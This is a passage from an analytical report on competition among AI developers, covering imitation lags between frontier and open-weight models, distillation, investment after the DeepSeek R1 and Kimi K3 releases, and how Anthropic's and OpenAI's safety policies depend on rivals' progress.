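The stakes in these experiments were small. The prize for winning the AI race was worth £2, and the prize in Montreal 5 Canadian dollars. Participants in Zurich earned about 40 to 45 Swiss francs for a 90-minute session. These sums can encourage people to think about their choices, but nobody's job or company depended on the result. People may take risks for £2 that they would avoid with billions of dollars at stake, or they may compete harder when losing would end their company.

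The participants were students or members of the public, and they decided alone. A company has specialists who can calculate the odds and a board that can reject a bad investment, which might prevent some of the overspending in the Zurich game. But executives spend other people's money and may care about winning for its own sake, so a company could overspend even more than a student. These experiments don't compare individuals with companies, so we can't tell from them whether companies would overspend more or less.

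The Zurich experiment also left out investors. In the 50-period games, participants began with 3,000 points to cover losses. A 40 percent chance of success on each of a player's 25 turns cost 2,400 points in total, so a player could buy it every time without earning anything. Full competition could therefore eliminate level players' income without forcing them to stop research. An AI developer with no income would have to persuade investors to keep funding it. The experiment supports the escape-competition effect, but it can't show whether that effect would outweigh a loss of funding.

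Participants also had better information than AI developers have. After every round of the Zurich, Montreal and AI race games, players saw what their rival had done. A developer might not learn for months that a competitor has built a better model, so it may respond late or speed up to match progress the competitor hasn't made.

In these experiments, a player who fell behind in one round could double their effort in the next, whereas an AI developer may have to wait a year or more for extra chips.

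## How quickly AI developers catch up with one another

Researchers estimate the imitation lag in the AI industry by comparing when different developers' models reached the same test scores. They have to estimate it because nobody sets the chance of catching up, unlike in the Zurich game, where the experimenters did.

### Changes of leader

Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on its Capabilities Index of more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

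These figures understate how secure the leading companies were, because they include cases where a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company, and in the other eight one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI held the lead for about 80 percent of the period, including three stretches of six to seven months, and only Google and Anthropic took it from OpenAI.

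In the step-by-step model of innovation, a leader eases off, but OpenAI set eight records while already ahead. Either it expected rivals to catch up soon or it had reasons to keep improving that were unrelated to them. Some of the records were tiny, such as GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point improvement on GPT-5, which was well within the margin of error. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

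### How to calculate a lag

The simplest way to measure how quickly developers catch up is to pick a model and see when each rival first released one that scored at least as high. The table does this for two OpenAI models, o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), using Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Developer | Months to match o1 | Months to match GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.4 | 3.4 |
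| Anthropic | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| xAI | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Alibaba | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Moonshot | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Meta | 15.7 | 8.0 |

Small differences in scores can change these figures a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, just short of GPT-5's 150. If that counts as a match, Anthropic's second lag falls from 6.0 months to 3.6.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This method allows an open-weight model to match an older leader even if it scores slightly lower. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

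Even Epoch AI's stricter rule gives shorter lags than the table, because it measures from the last day of the older model's lead rather than the first day that any model reached the score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151 in April 2026. The last leader below that score was GPT-5 Pro, which Google overtook in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind by the stricter rule. Measured as in the table, from the day GPT-5 first reached 150, the lag was 8.4 months. The longer figure is more relevant to a developer that wants to know how long it can profit from a new capability.

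The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the first closed model (one that outsiders can't download) to reach its score. GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of tests, and 6.9 months behind on Epoch AI's scores.

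The gap in scores also suggests a lag longer than four months. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

### Lags in hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model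 that was not at the frontier even when new.

AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its later range of 4 to 7 months suggests that followers were getting closer. But GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026 or earlier, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that brought some of the largest jumps it has seen. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tests.

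Taken together, estimates of the gap in general capability don't show it steadily narrowing. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier between January 2023 and October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models, some of them closed, have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates a gap of four to eight months for open models, but describes it as having narrowed over two years.

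### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests without making them equally good at other work. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. The longer lag on AISI's simulated attack could reflect a similar problem, because many customers want AI to finish long projects rather than short exercises. But AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

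Most estimates of the lag also compare release dates, although the frontier includes models that only their developers can use. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In July, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3's score. That put xAI less than three months behind o3's release but more than six months behind its announcement. The version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released, and xAI may also have had its model before July. Comparing release dates understates the lag only if the leader waits longer than the follower to release a finished model.

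However, AISI probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adjust its setup to get the best results from them.

### Closer ratings on a leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses people's preferences to measure how close competitors are. On the LM Arena website, people see two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. These choices determine the models' ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time.

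The study covers 422 models from 59 organisations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and its advantage over the 50th fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold over the same period, so the gap narrowed not only because the same companies released more models.

Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. The study compares how far a developer was behind its best rival in a category, such as coding or mathematics, with how much its next model improved there. A gap 10 points larger came with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because a model that scores badly by chance will usually have a better successor, but the study's checks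 suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

The study doesn't establish that competition caused followers to catch up. Followers may improve faster simply because a level is easier to reach once another developer has reached it. Ratings could also converge because voters find it harder to choose between two good answers, even when one model can do much more difficult work. This might partly explain why ratings moved closer while open-weight models' lag on Epoch AI's index did not shrink.

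### How followers catch up

It is hard to tell whether a developer caught up through published research or independent discovery, because developers rarely explain where their ideas came from. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, provide some evidence. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 but hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In Epoch AI's data, the first two models from other developers to match its score were DeepSeek's R1 on January 20, 2025 and a Google model the next day. Neither company could have copied the other's finished model in a day. Both knew from OpenAI that the approach worked, and they may already have been pursuing it. DeepSeek then published its method and the model's parameters, which made it easier for others to catch up.

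Open-weight models still trailed the frontier when R1 arrived, because OpenAI had already released o1. But R1's lag was much shorter than that of the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, which took more than a year according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a single set of machine-learning tasks.

Researchers who change companies bring knowledge that their former employers don't publish, such as which experiments failed. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. Its best model had been about 12 points behind the frontier that April, and a year later its Muse Spark model was 6 points behind. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the new staff may explain only part of the improvement.

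Followers also need less compute than the leader did. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the training compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, a developer could expect to need 2.2 times less compute over that period. That leaves a factor of about three unexplained. DeepSeek might have had unusually good methods, trained on another company's outputs, or prepared specifically for the tests. The estimate of GPT-5's compute could also be wrong, since Epoch AI labels it speculative.

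### How much distillation explains

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, of which it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that such companies' rapid progress depends significantly on what they extract from American models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI later began sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

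If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens that developers use in the first stage of training. But distillation matters most in later stages, when a smaller number of good examples can teach a model how to use tools or work through a problem. The number of tokens alone therefore doesn't show how much the three companies gained.

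The three companies' later results don't match the amount of copying alleged. MiniMax allegedly copied the most, but its M3 scored 147.8 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, below DeepSeek's V4-Pro (149.2) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.0), both released in April. If distillation were the main source of these companies' progress, MiniMax should have done better. But three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and some copying may have gone undetected.

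Distillation might also explain where followers remain weak. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that it was the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. Leading developers block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer such answers for followers to train on. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2, from another developer, to be significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

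In the model by Sen and colleagues, a developer that relied entirely on distillation would always be a follower. Moonshot's progress is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, 4.4 months after an OpenAI model first passed that score. Moonshot had lagged much further behind o1 and GPT-5.

### Prices after a model has been matched

Once a follower matches a model, customers can often get the same work done for much less. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cyber tasks that both models always solved. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost \$15.17 a task, compared with \$6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost \$12.50, compared with \$0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

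These savings matter only if the cheaper model can do work that customers pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that R1 attracted attention in 2025 but did almost no economically valuable work. It also argues that by August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above \$65 billion.

Anthropic relies on models less than six months old, which fits this account because open-weight developers take about that long to match a frontier model. But the reason might also be that its customers switch to each new model as soon as it comes out, whether or not a cheaper rival exists.

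### Chips, capital and distribution

Most companies lack the money and chips to reach the frontier, but having them doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch AI's speculative estimates imply that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored three points lower.

Narayanan and Kapur argue that capital doesn't protect the leading developers from one another, because they all face similar costs. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which they cite, takes the opposing view that a shortage of compute will keep profit margins high. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end, as shortages did in earlier infrastructure booms. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded fibre capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, and the collapse in prices that followed wiped out about \$2 trillion of market value. One exception they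 give is chipmaking, where the Taiwanese company TSMC earns lasting profits because it has almost no competition in making the most advanced chips.

Companies that already sell other software have an advantage in distributing AI. Microsoft can include its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google can include Gemini in Workspace, so customers may see the AI as free. OpenAI and Anthropic have to win customers separately, and they often rent computing capacity from their competitors.

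### Moats in applications

Customers who buy only access to a model can switch easily, because routing services let them change providers without rewriting much of their software. On one such service, OpenRouter, the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. The effective number is how many equally popular developers would make the market equally concentrated. People who use a routing service probably find switching easier than most, so this growth overstates how readily other customers switch.

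Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to escape this price competition by selling applications built on their models. An application can store a customer's documents, past conversations and working procedures. Employees learn to use one company's tools and may forget how to work without them. Buyers also tend to stay with a supplier they trust when the quality of the work is hard to judge, as with legal or consulting advice.

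Some of this has already happened. OpenAI has long earned more from ChatGPT than from selling direct access to its models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who liked its personality protested, and the company brought it back in response.

These moats may not become strong. Much of the information that would tie a company to an AI agent is stored in older systems from firms such as Salesforce and SAP, and AI developers can't easily access it. Large customers can insist on contracts that let them take their data elsewhere. OpenAI tried to build a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, but it didn't create the kind of network that keeps people on Windows. The record in other industries is mixed. IBM moved successfully from hardware into services, while telecom companies tried for years to earn more from what people did on their networks and mostly failed.

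The strength of each moat therefore depends on whether the competitor is a newcomer or another leading developer:

| Layer | Against newcomers | Against other leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Moderate: often six months or more to match | Weak: often three to six months |
| Chips and capital | Strong | Weak while rivals can raise similar sums |
| Distribution | Strong | Strong for Google and Microsoft, weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic |
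| Applications | Moderate, and probably growing | Uncertain, because most business customers have only begun to build their work around AI agents |

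## How AI investment has responded to competition

A follower has turned out to be closer to the leading AI developers than investors thought at least twice, when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Share prices fell both times, but the companies that pay for most AI data centres went on to spend more. If fast copying reduces funding for AI research, investment should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly, after these releases.

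### After DeepSeek's R1

On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 percent. The company lost \$589 billion of market value, which Nusca (2025) describes as the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Shares in Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses \$589 billion in market cap*.

For two reasons, investors doubted that the recent heavy spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to need far less hardware than its rivals, so developers might buy fewer chips. It also came from a follower, so the leaders might not keep their customers long enough to recover their costs. Only the second reason is about copying, and the fall in Nvidia's shares doesn't show how much each reason mattered. *Nvidia sheds \$589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports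 that Nvidia welcomed R1 as an example of models that improve by using more computing power while they answer. On that view, R1 would increase demand for chips.

After R1's release in January 2025, the large technology companies increased their capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Bloomberg reported in *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge* that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about \$78 billion in the third quarter, 89 percent more than a year earlier, and that all three raised their forecasts. Microsoft's finance chief said the company had expected to catch up with demand by then but had not. Some of this spending would have gone ahead regardless of R1, because companies order capacity far in advance. But the plans they made for 2026, well after R1, were much larger again.

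| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|
| 2025, actual | \$410bn |
| 2026, as planned in April 2026 | up to \$725bn |
| 2026, as planned in autumn 2026 | about \$745bn |

The first figure comes from Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* and the second from Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. The third is the sum of the company plans reported in LaC News24's Italian article *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and is 82 percent above the 2025 total.

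These totals overstate the growth in computing power, because shortages have pushed up the prices of memory chips and other parts. They also include data centres that serve customers rather than support research.

### After Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a better test of the fear of copying, because investors worried more about its low price than about how few chips it needed. Moonshot charged \$15 per million output tokens, about a third of what the leading American models cost, according to *Kiinalainen tekoälymalli suisti siruosakkeet karhumarkkinaan* (2026), an article on the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes a lot of memory.

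The market reaction is harder to interpret because chip stocks were already falling when Moonshot presented K3 on Friday, July 17. Nvidia's shares closed 2.2 percent lower that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). An index of American-listed chip companies fell 1.6 percent, after losing about 8.5 percent earlier in the week. CNA's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* lists other causes, including investors taking profits, investors who had borrowed to buy shares, and a report that Google's next model was months late. The index had risen 105 percent between March and June, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips Stocks Sink Into Bear Market As 105% AI Rally Fizzles*, and was still up 65 percent for the year after the fall.

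Investors also disagreed about which companies K3 would hurt. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that shares in Z.ai, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, lost almost 40 percent in two trading days. Chinese chipmakers' shares rose because traders expected competing developers to buy more hardware. One analyst said estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined value had fallen by \$314 billion, but neither company was publicly traded at the time, so no market price confirms this.

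The following week, Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending by \$15 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Alphabet had probably decided on most of that increase before K3 came out. But three months later it had not reduced the forecast, and its finance chief expected spending to "increase significantly" in 2027, according to Huamani's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026).

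### Why a share price doesn't measure research

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn over many years. Nvidia's one-day loss in market value of \$589 billion was larger than the four technology companies' combined capital spending in 2025, so it can't have represented cancelled orders for that year. Investors had lowered their expectations of Nvidia's earnings in the more distant future, which did not reduce the cash held by any AI developer.

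Higher spending can itself cause share prices to fall. Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 7 percent after it raised its spending forecast in July. They fell another 12.6 percent on October 29, after it reported spending more on equipment in the third quarter than its operations generated in cash, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Disappointing quarterly advertising results also contributed to that fall. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* adds that investors in AI worry both that companies are spending too much and that they will fall behind rivals by spending too little.

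When a company's share price falls, it has to give up more ownership to raise the same amount by selling new shares. Shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus, some unnamed investors cut their estimate of its value from about \$2 trillion to \$1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about \$1.5 trillion, the company itself still received about \$79.4 billion. To raise that money, it gave up 5.3 percent of the company, compared with the 4.0 percent it would have given up at \$2 trillion.

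Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At \$83 A Share In \$81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, in a week when the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell by 4.4 percent. Four months earlier, K3, an open-weight model, had come close to the frontier. Few investors would have paid \$83 a share if they had believed that copying would soon wipe out Anthropic's profits.

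### Falling prices and rising revenue

Once competitors match a model, customers can pay far less for the same work. The savings were 60 and 98 percent in the AI Security Institute's two comparisons on hacking tasks. Anthropic's revenue still grew enormously.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | \$4.7bn | not available |
| April to June | \$11.6bn | 145% |
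| July to September | \$17.0bn | 47% |

The table combines the filing's figures, as reported in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), with a nine-month total from CNBC, quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Part-year figures in an American prospectus are normally unaudited. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts and doesn't expect to go public before 2027, so estimates of its revenue rest on its own statements and on press reports, some based on anonymous sources.

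Narayanan and Kapur argue that falling token prices need not hurt developers, because cheaper AI can attract enough extra use to maintain or even raise revenue. After a 60 percent price cut, customers would have to use 2.5 times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same. If customers move to a newer, more capable model that costs as much as the old one did, the old model's falling price hardly affects its developer.

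Anthropic's filing gives a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who had left. Easy copying had evidently not driven most of these customers away by September 2026.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when K3 came out. Cheaper rivals may have contributed, but a company's growth rate usually falls as it gets larger, and Anthropic didn't have enough compute to meet demand. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

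### The months in which a model pays for itself

Copying could reduce investment in AI even while revenue is growing. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues that a developer recovers a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was criticising government restrictions that delay a model's release, since every week of delay uses up part of this period. Faster copying would also shorten the period, because rivals would catch up sooner.

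Suppose a model costs $C$ to develop and is on sale for $T$ months. It earns $m$ a month, after the cost of serving customers, until rivals match it in month $W$, and a smaller amount $m'$ a month from then on. The return on the developer's investment is

$$R = \frac{mW + m'(T-W)}{C} - 1$$

If the model costs \$4 billion, stays on sale for a year, and earns \$1 billion a month at first and \$0.1 billion a month after rivals match it, the return depends heavily on $W$:

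| Months before rivals match the model | Total earnings | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | \$6.6bn | 65% |
| 5 | \$5.7bn | 42.5% |
| 4 | \$4.8bn | 20% |
| 3 | \$3.9bn | −2.5% |
| 2 | \$3.0bn | −25% |

Each month cut from the developer's lead lowers its return by 22.5 percentage points, and each week by about 5. The developer breaks even if its lead lasts 3.1 months. Leading developers often match one another in three to six months, so a small change in how quickly rivals catch up could determine whether a model like this one is worth building. The costs and earnings in this example are invented, however, and Ball doesn't say what share of the cost a real developer recovers before rivals catch up.

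A growing market can make up for a shorter lead. If monthly earnings were 50 percent higher throughout, a four-month lead would bring in \$7.2 billion, more than the six-month lead in the table. But if the next model also cost 50 percent more, the return would still be 20 percent. So as copying gets faster, developers can keep investing only if earnings grow faster than the cost of training. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew nearly 15-fold and its compute and infrastructure costs grew fourfold, according to Hindustan Times.

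Copying shortens the period in which the leading developer earns its profits, but a government delay does so only if some rivals escape it, as foreign developers of open-weight models might. If a government delayed every developer's models equally, the followers' models would also arrive later, and the leader would earn its profits later but for just as long.

### Who pays for the research

Developers that belong to larger companies should be the least sensitive to copying, because they can pay for research with profits from other businesses. Alphabet took in \$82 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. Such companies can also keep spending when their investors object. Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans in April 2026. Alphabet's shares rose by nearly 7 percent and Meta's fell by more than 6 percent, which Business Standard attributes to Google's growing income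 from selling cloud services, a business Meta doesn't have. Meta kept its higher budget, even though Mark Zuckerberg admitted that the company had no very precise plan for how each AI product would develop.

But this independence is shrinking. Alphabet spent \$5.9 billion more on equipment in the second quarter than its operations brought in, its first such shortfall as a public company, and the gap grew to \$9.1 billion in the third. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued \$218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Meta wants to raise up to \$95 billion by selling shares. As these companies rely more on outside money, their spending will depend more on what investors believe about competition. Oracle is closest to a limit, because the ratings firm S&P Global has cut its credit rating to one notch above junk.

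Anthropic has relied on investors from the beginning, but by mid-2026 it no longer seemed short of money. In June it held enough cash and short-term investments to pay for more than seven years of compute at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. Chips and data centres were scarcer than money, so in the short run the higher profits from a stronger moat might have bought Anthropic little extra compute. If every developer had more to spend, they might mainly have bid up the price of chips.

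That comfortable position depends on further growth. According to figures from Tully, the computing contracts that Anthropic can't cancel equal about six and a half years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If copying stopped its revenue from growing, Anthropic could not quickly reduce its spending on compute. It would first have to find other uses for the chips it had already ordered, raise more money, or find someone to take over its contracts.

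Developers of open-weight models seem to have the least to gain from research, since anyone can run what they produce. They can still earn money by running their models for customers. Moonshot, for example, sold access to K3 for about two weeks before it planned to release the parameters. Investors have also funded this approach. DeepSeek raised more than \$7.4 billion in its first funding round, in June 2026, at a valuation above \$50 billion, according to Lenta.ru's *Новая китайская ИИ-модель обвалила котировки крупнейших мировых компаний* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic received from its share sale. The gap fits the view that developers who give up protection from competitors attract less capital, but American restrictions on chips and investment would also hold back a Chinese company.

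The fall in Z.ai's share price suggests that competition from open-weight models may hurt other open-weight developers more than it hurts closed developers. A customer using a free model has little reason to stay with it when a better free model appears.

### Spending and pace

Higher spending doesn't guarantee faster progress, but the available measures show no slowdown. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, depending on the dates compared. The rise has been steady even as spending grew by about 80 percent in a single year. If each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, compute that grows by the same percentage every year should raise the index by the same number of points every year.

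By the same estimate, if copying had cut the growth of training compute from fourfold to twofold a year, the index would have risen about 4.5 points less each year, a reduction of nearly a third, even if algorithms had kept improving at the same rate. A slowdown that large would probably have been visible within a year or two.

A smaller effect would not be detectable in the index scores. If developers had 20 percent less training compute than they would have had with stronger moats, the frontier would be about 1.4 points lower, or about five weeks of progress. Less compute for experiments might double the gap, but single models have moved the index by more than this.

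### Other reasons for the boom

Investors' expectations of enormous returns could explain why investment kept growing, even without competition. If copying halves the share of an innovation's value that a developer keeps, but the value investors expect triples, the expected reward for research still rises by half. Business Standard quotes Lee Sustar, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who thinks companies keep making these investments because the potential payoff from leading in AI seems so high. This explanation is difficult to separate from competition because the payoff from leading is what rivals compete for.

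Cheap capital probably helped in some periods, but it can't fully explain the investment. Alphabet still planned to spend more in 2027 even though borrowing costs and bond yields were rising in the autumn of 2026. Some money also comes from suppliers who benefit if AI developers buy more. For example, Nvidia agreed to buy \$10 billion of shares in Anthropic, which runs its models partly on Nvidia's chips. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American think tank, warns that such circular financing may concentrate the market further. It could also keep investment high after ordinary investors have lost confidence.

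Governments have their own reasons to support AI. One fund manager expects the Chinese government's backing for open models to increase spending on domestic chips. CNAS recommends that the American government keep helping companies build data centres and keep restricting China's access to advanced AI. A government-backed developer may continue its research even if copying makes it unprofitable.

Better algorithms could have hidden a loss of investment by reducing the compute, and so the money, needed to keep frontier AI advancing at the same pace. Weak moats may have helped by letting those algorithms spread among rivals.

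Followers came close to the frontier twice in 2025 and 2026, and spending rose afterwards, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that copying reduces investment. But the record can't show how much developers would have spent in the same market if they had been protected from copying, or whether fear of rivals caused the increase. It is also too early to judge K3's effect on pace. Computing capacity takes so long to arrive that, if K3 made any developers more cautious, the resulting shortfall in chips would not appear until the second half of 2027.

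## What developers say and do about speed when rivals are close

Developers sometimes explain why they sped up or slowed down, which investment totals can't show. These explanations are most useful when they concern a decision with a known date, because outsiders can then check what changed and what rivals were doing at the time.

### Two "code reds"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, according to press reports, Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved staff from research and other departments to AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

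Bard first ran on a small version of LaMDA, a language model Google had presented in 2021, so Google's first response to ChatGPT brought forward a release but didn't advance the frontier. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thinks ChatGPT caught Google unprepared, although Google had developed the underlying technology itself. Google affected research more directly in April 2023, when it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. It announced the first Gemini models that December. Pooling the groups' chips and researchers may have sped up progress, but Google may have been responding to the demand for chatbots as much as to OpenAI.

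OpenAI declared a code red in December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. This case is easier to interpret because demand for chatbots was already clear, so the news was mainly about a rival. According to press reports of a memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. Training a frontier model from scratch takes longer than that, so the code red could have affected only the last stages of the model's development and its release date. It may have helped later models more if the reassigned staff stayed in research, but postponing advertising also delayed income that could have paid for chips.

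Falling behind doesn't always make a company speed up. Siegler notes that by August 2026 the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. Amazon says it still wants to build frontier models, but Siegler thinks it is trying less hard than others. This resembles the racing models in which a follower far behind reduces its effort. However, Microsoft and Amazon also own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so unlike the followers in those models, they profit when the leaders succeed.

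### Policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, promised to temporarily stop training more powerful models if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet.

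Anthropic's new policy makes some delays depend on how close its competitors are. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

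Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead. If it means three months, a developer six months ahead could have to wait up to three months while its rivals caught up, but a developer two months ahead would not have to wait. Leading developers often match one another in three to six months, so whether this commitment ever delays anything could depend on how quickly rivals imitate the leader.

Close rivals can also slow Anthropic down under the same policy. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a good case that the model is safe, it will delay its own work until its own precautions are at least as strong as theirs. The effect of close rivals therefore depends on how careful they are. Anthropic also says it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so for safety.

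The old promise may have slowed research less than it seemed to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes one of Anthropic's arguments for the change, which is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to conclude that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because that conclusion could force it to adopt very costly protections or pause.

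OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, includes a clause about competitors. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

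Relaxing these requirements would affect releases more often than research. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards only before release for models that reach its "High" level of capability, but also during development for those that reach "Critical". So a careless rival could directly speed up OpenAI's research only if OpenAI relaxed its rules for Critical models. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because of a security incident and its next model's hacking ability, not because of a competitor's release.

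### Whether racing is in a developer's interest

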